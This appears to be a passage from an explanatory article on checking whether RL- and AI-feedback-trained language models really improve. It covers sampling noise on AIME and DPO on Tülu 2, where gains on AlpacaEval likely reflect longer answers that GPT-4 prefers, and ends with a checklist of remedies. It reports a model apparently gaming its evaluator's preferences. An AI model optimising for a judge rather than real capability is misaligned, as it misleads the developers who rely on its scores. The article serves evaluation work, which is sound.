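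Noise of this size can make a model appear to improve when it has not. Open-RS is a series of small models trained with reinforcement learning, with reported improvements of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% and its starting model 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0%. Single runs of DeepScaleR had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which falls to about 2.1 for an average of ten runs, so its 8.3-point lead over the starting model is unlikely to come from sampling noise.

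They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, and tuning the sampling settings separately for each model. Tuning these settings on the test questions can bias the result, because developers then keep the luckiest score. Repeated runs also don't show how much the result would change if the developers trained the model again, or how the model would do on a different 30 problems. Developers would need to repeat the training to measure the first, and use a larger test to estimate the second.

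### The checks applied to Tülu 2 7B

DPO raised the 7B Tülu 2 model's AlpacaEval score by 11.2 points but did not improve its MT-Bench score.

The AlpacaEval gain is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. With 805 instructions, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, and the gain is more than five times that. But the gain comes from a single training run.

Longer answers probably explain part of the gain. The odds of winning are a fairer measure here than percentage points, because win rates near 100% have little room to rise. DPO doubled the odds at 7B, where answers became 15% longer. It multiplied them by 2.3 at 13B and by 3 at 70B, where answers became 37% and 40% longer. Larger gains in odds therefore went with larger increases in length, but three models are too few to separate the effect of length from that of model size. In percentage points, the smallest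 model gained the most, although its answers grew the least. Dubois and colleagues published their length correction after Tülu 2 came out, but the model's weights are public, so anyone could now calculate the corrected score. DPO gave Tülu 3 a large gain on the length-controlled benchmark, so such improvements can survive the correction.

The evaluator is a more serious concern, because GPT-4 also rated the training answers. If DPO had only taught the model to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, its MT-Bench score should probably have risen too. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few to rule this out. If scores vary by about 2.5 points from question to question, the average has a standard error of almost 0.3. Noise could therefore hide a gain like the 13B model's 0.3 points, but probably not a much larger one.

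Ivison and colleagues report contamination only for TruthfulQA. Searching UltraFeedback for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would be an easy additional check. The random-reward results are less of a concern here because the model is based on Llama 2 and DPO has no clipping rule, but there is no run with shuffled labels to confirm this.

Tests without a GPT-4 evaluator show no general improvement. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, coding rose by 3.1 points, and reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard fell by 3.0, although toxicity also fell. The model most likely learned to write single answers that GPT-4 prefers, partly because they are longer, without becoming more capable.

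A developer can run the same checks on any model trained with AI feedback:

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Win rate and answer length rise together | Report answer lengths and a length-controlled win rate |
| Evaluator | The judge also evaluates, or only judged scores rise | Use an evaluator from another company and add tests with known answers, fact checks and safety tests |
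| Contamination | The model completes truncated test questions, or gains only on old tests | Remove overlapping prompts and test on newer questions |
| Uninformative reward | Scores rise with random rewards, or in only one model family | Train a control with random rewards or shuffled labels, use a second model family, and give the starting model its best prompt |
| Noise | The gain comes from one run on a few dozen questions | Average at least ten runs, report the spread, use a larger test and repeat the training |
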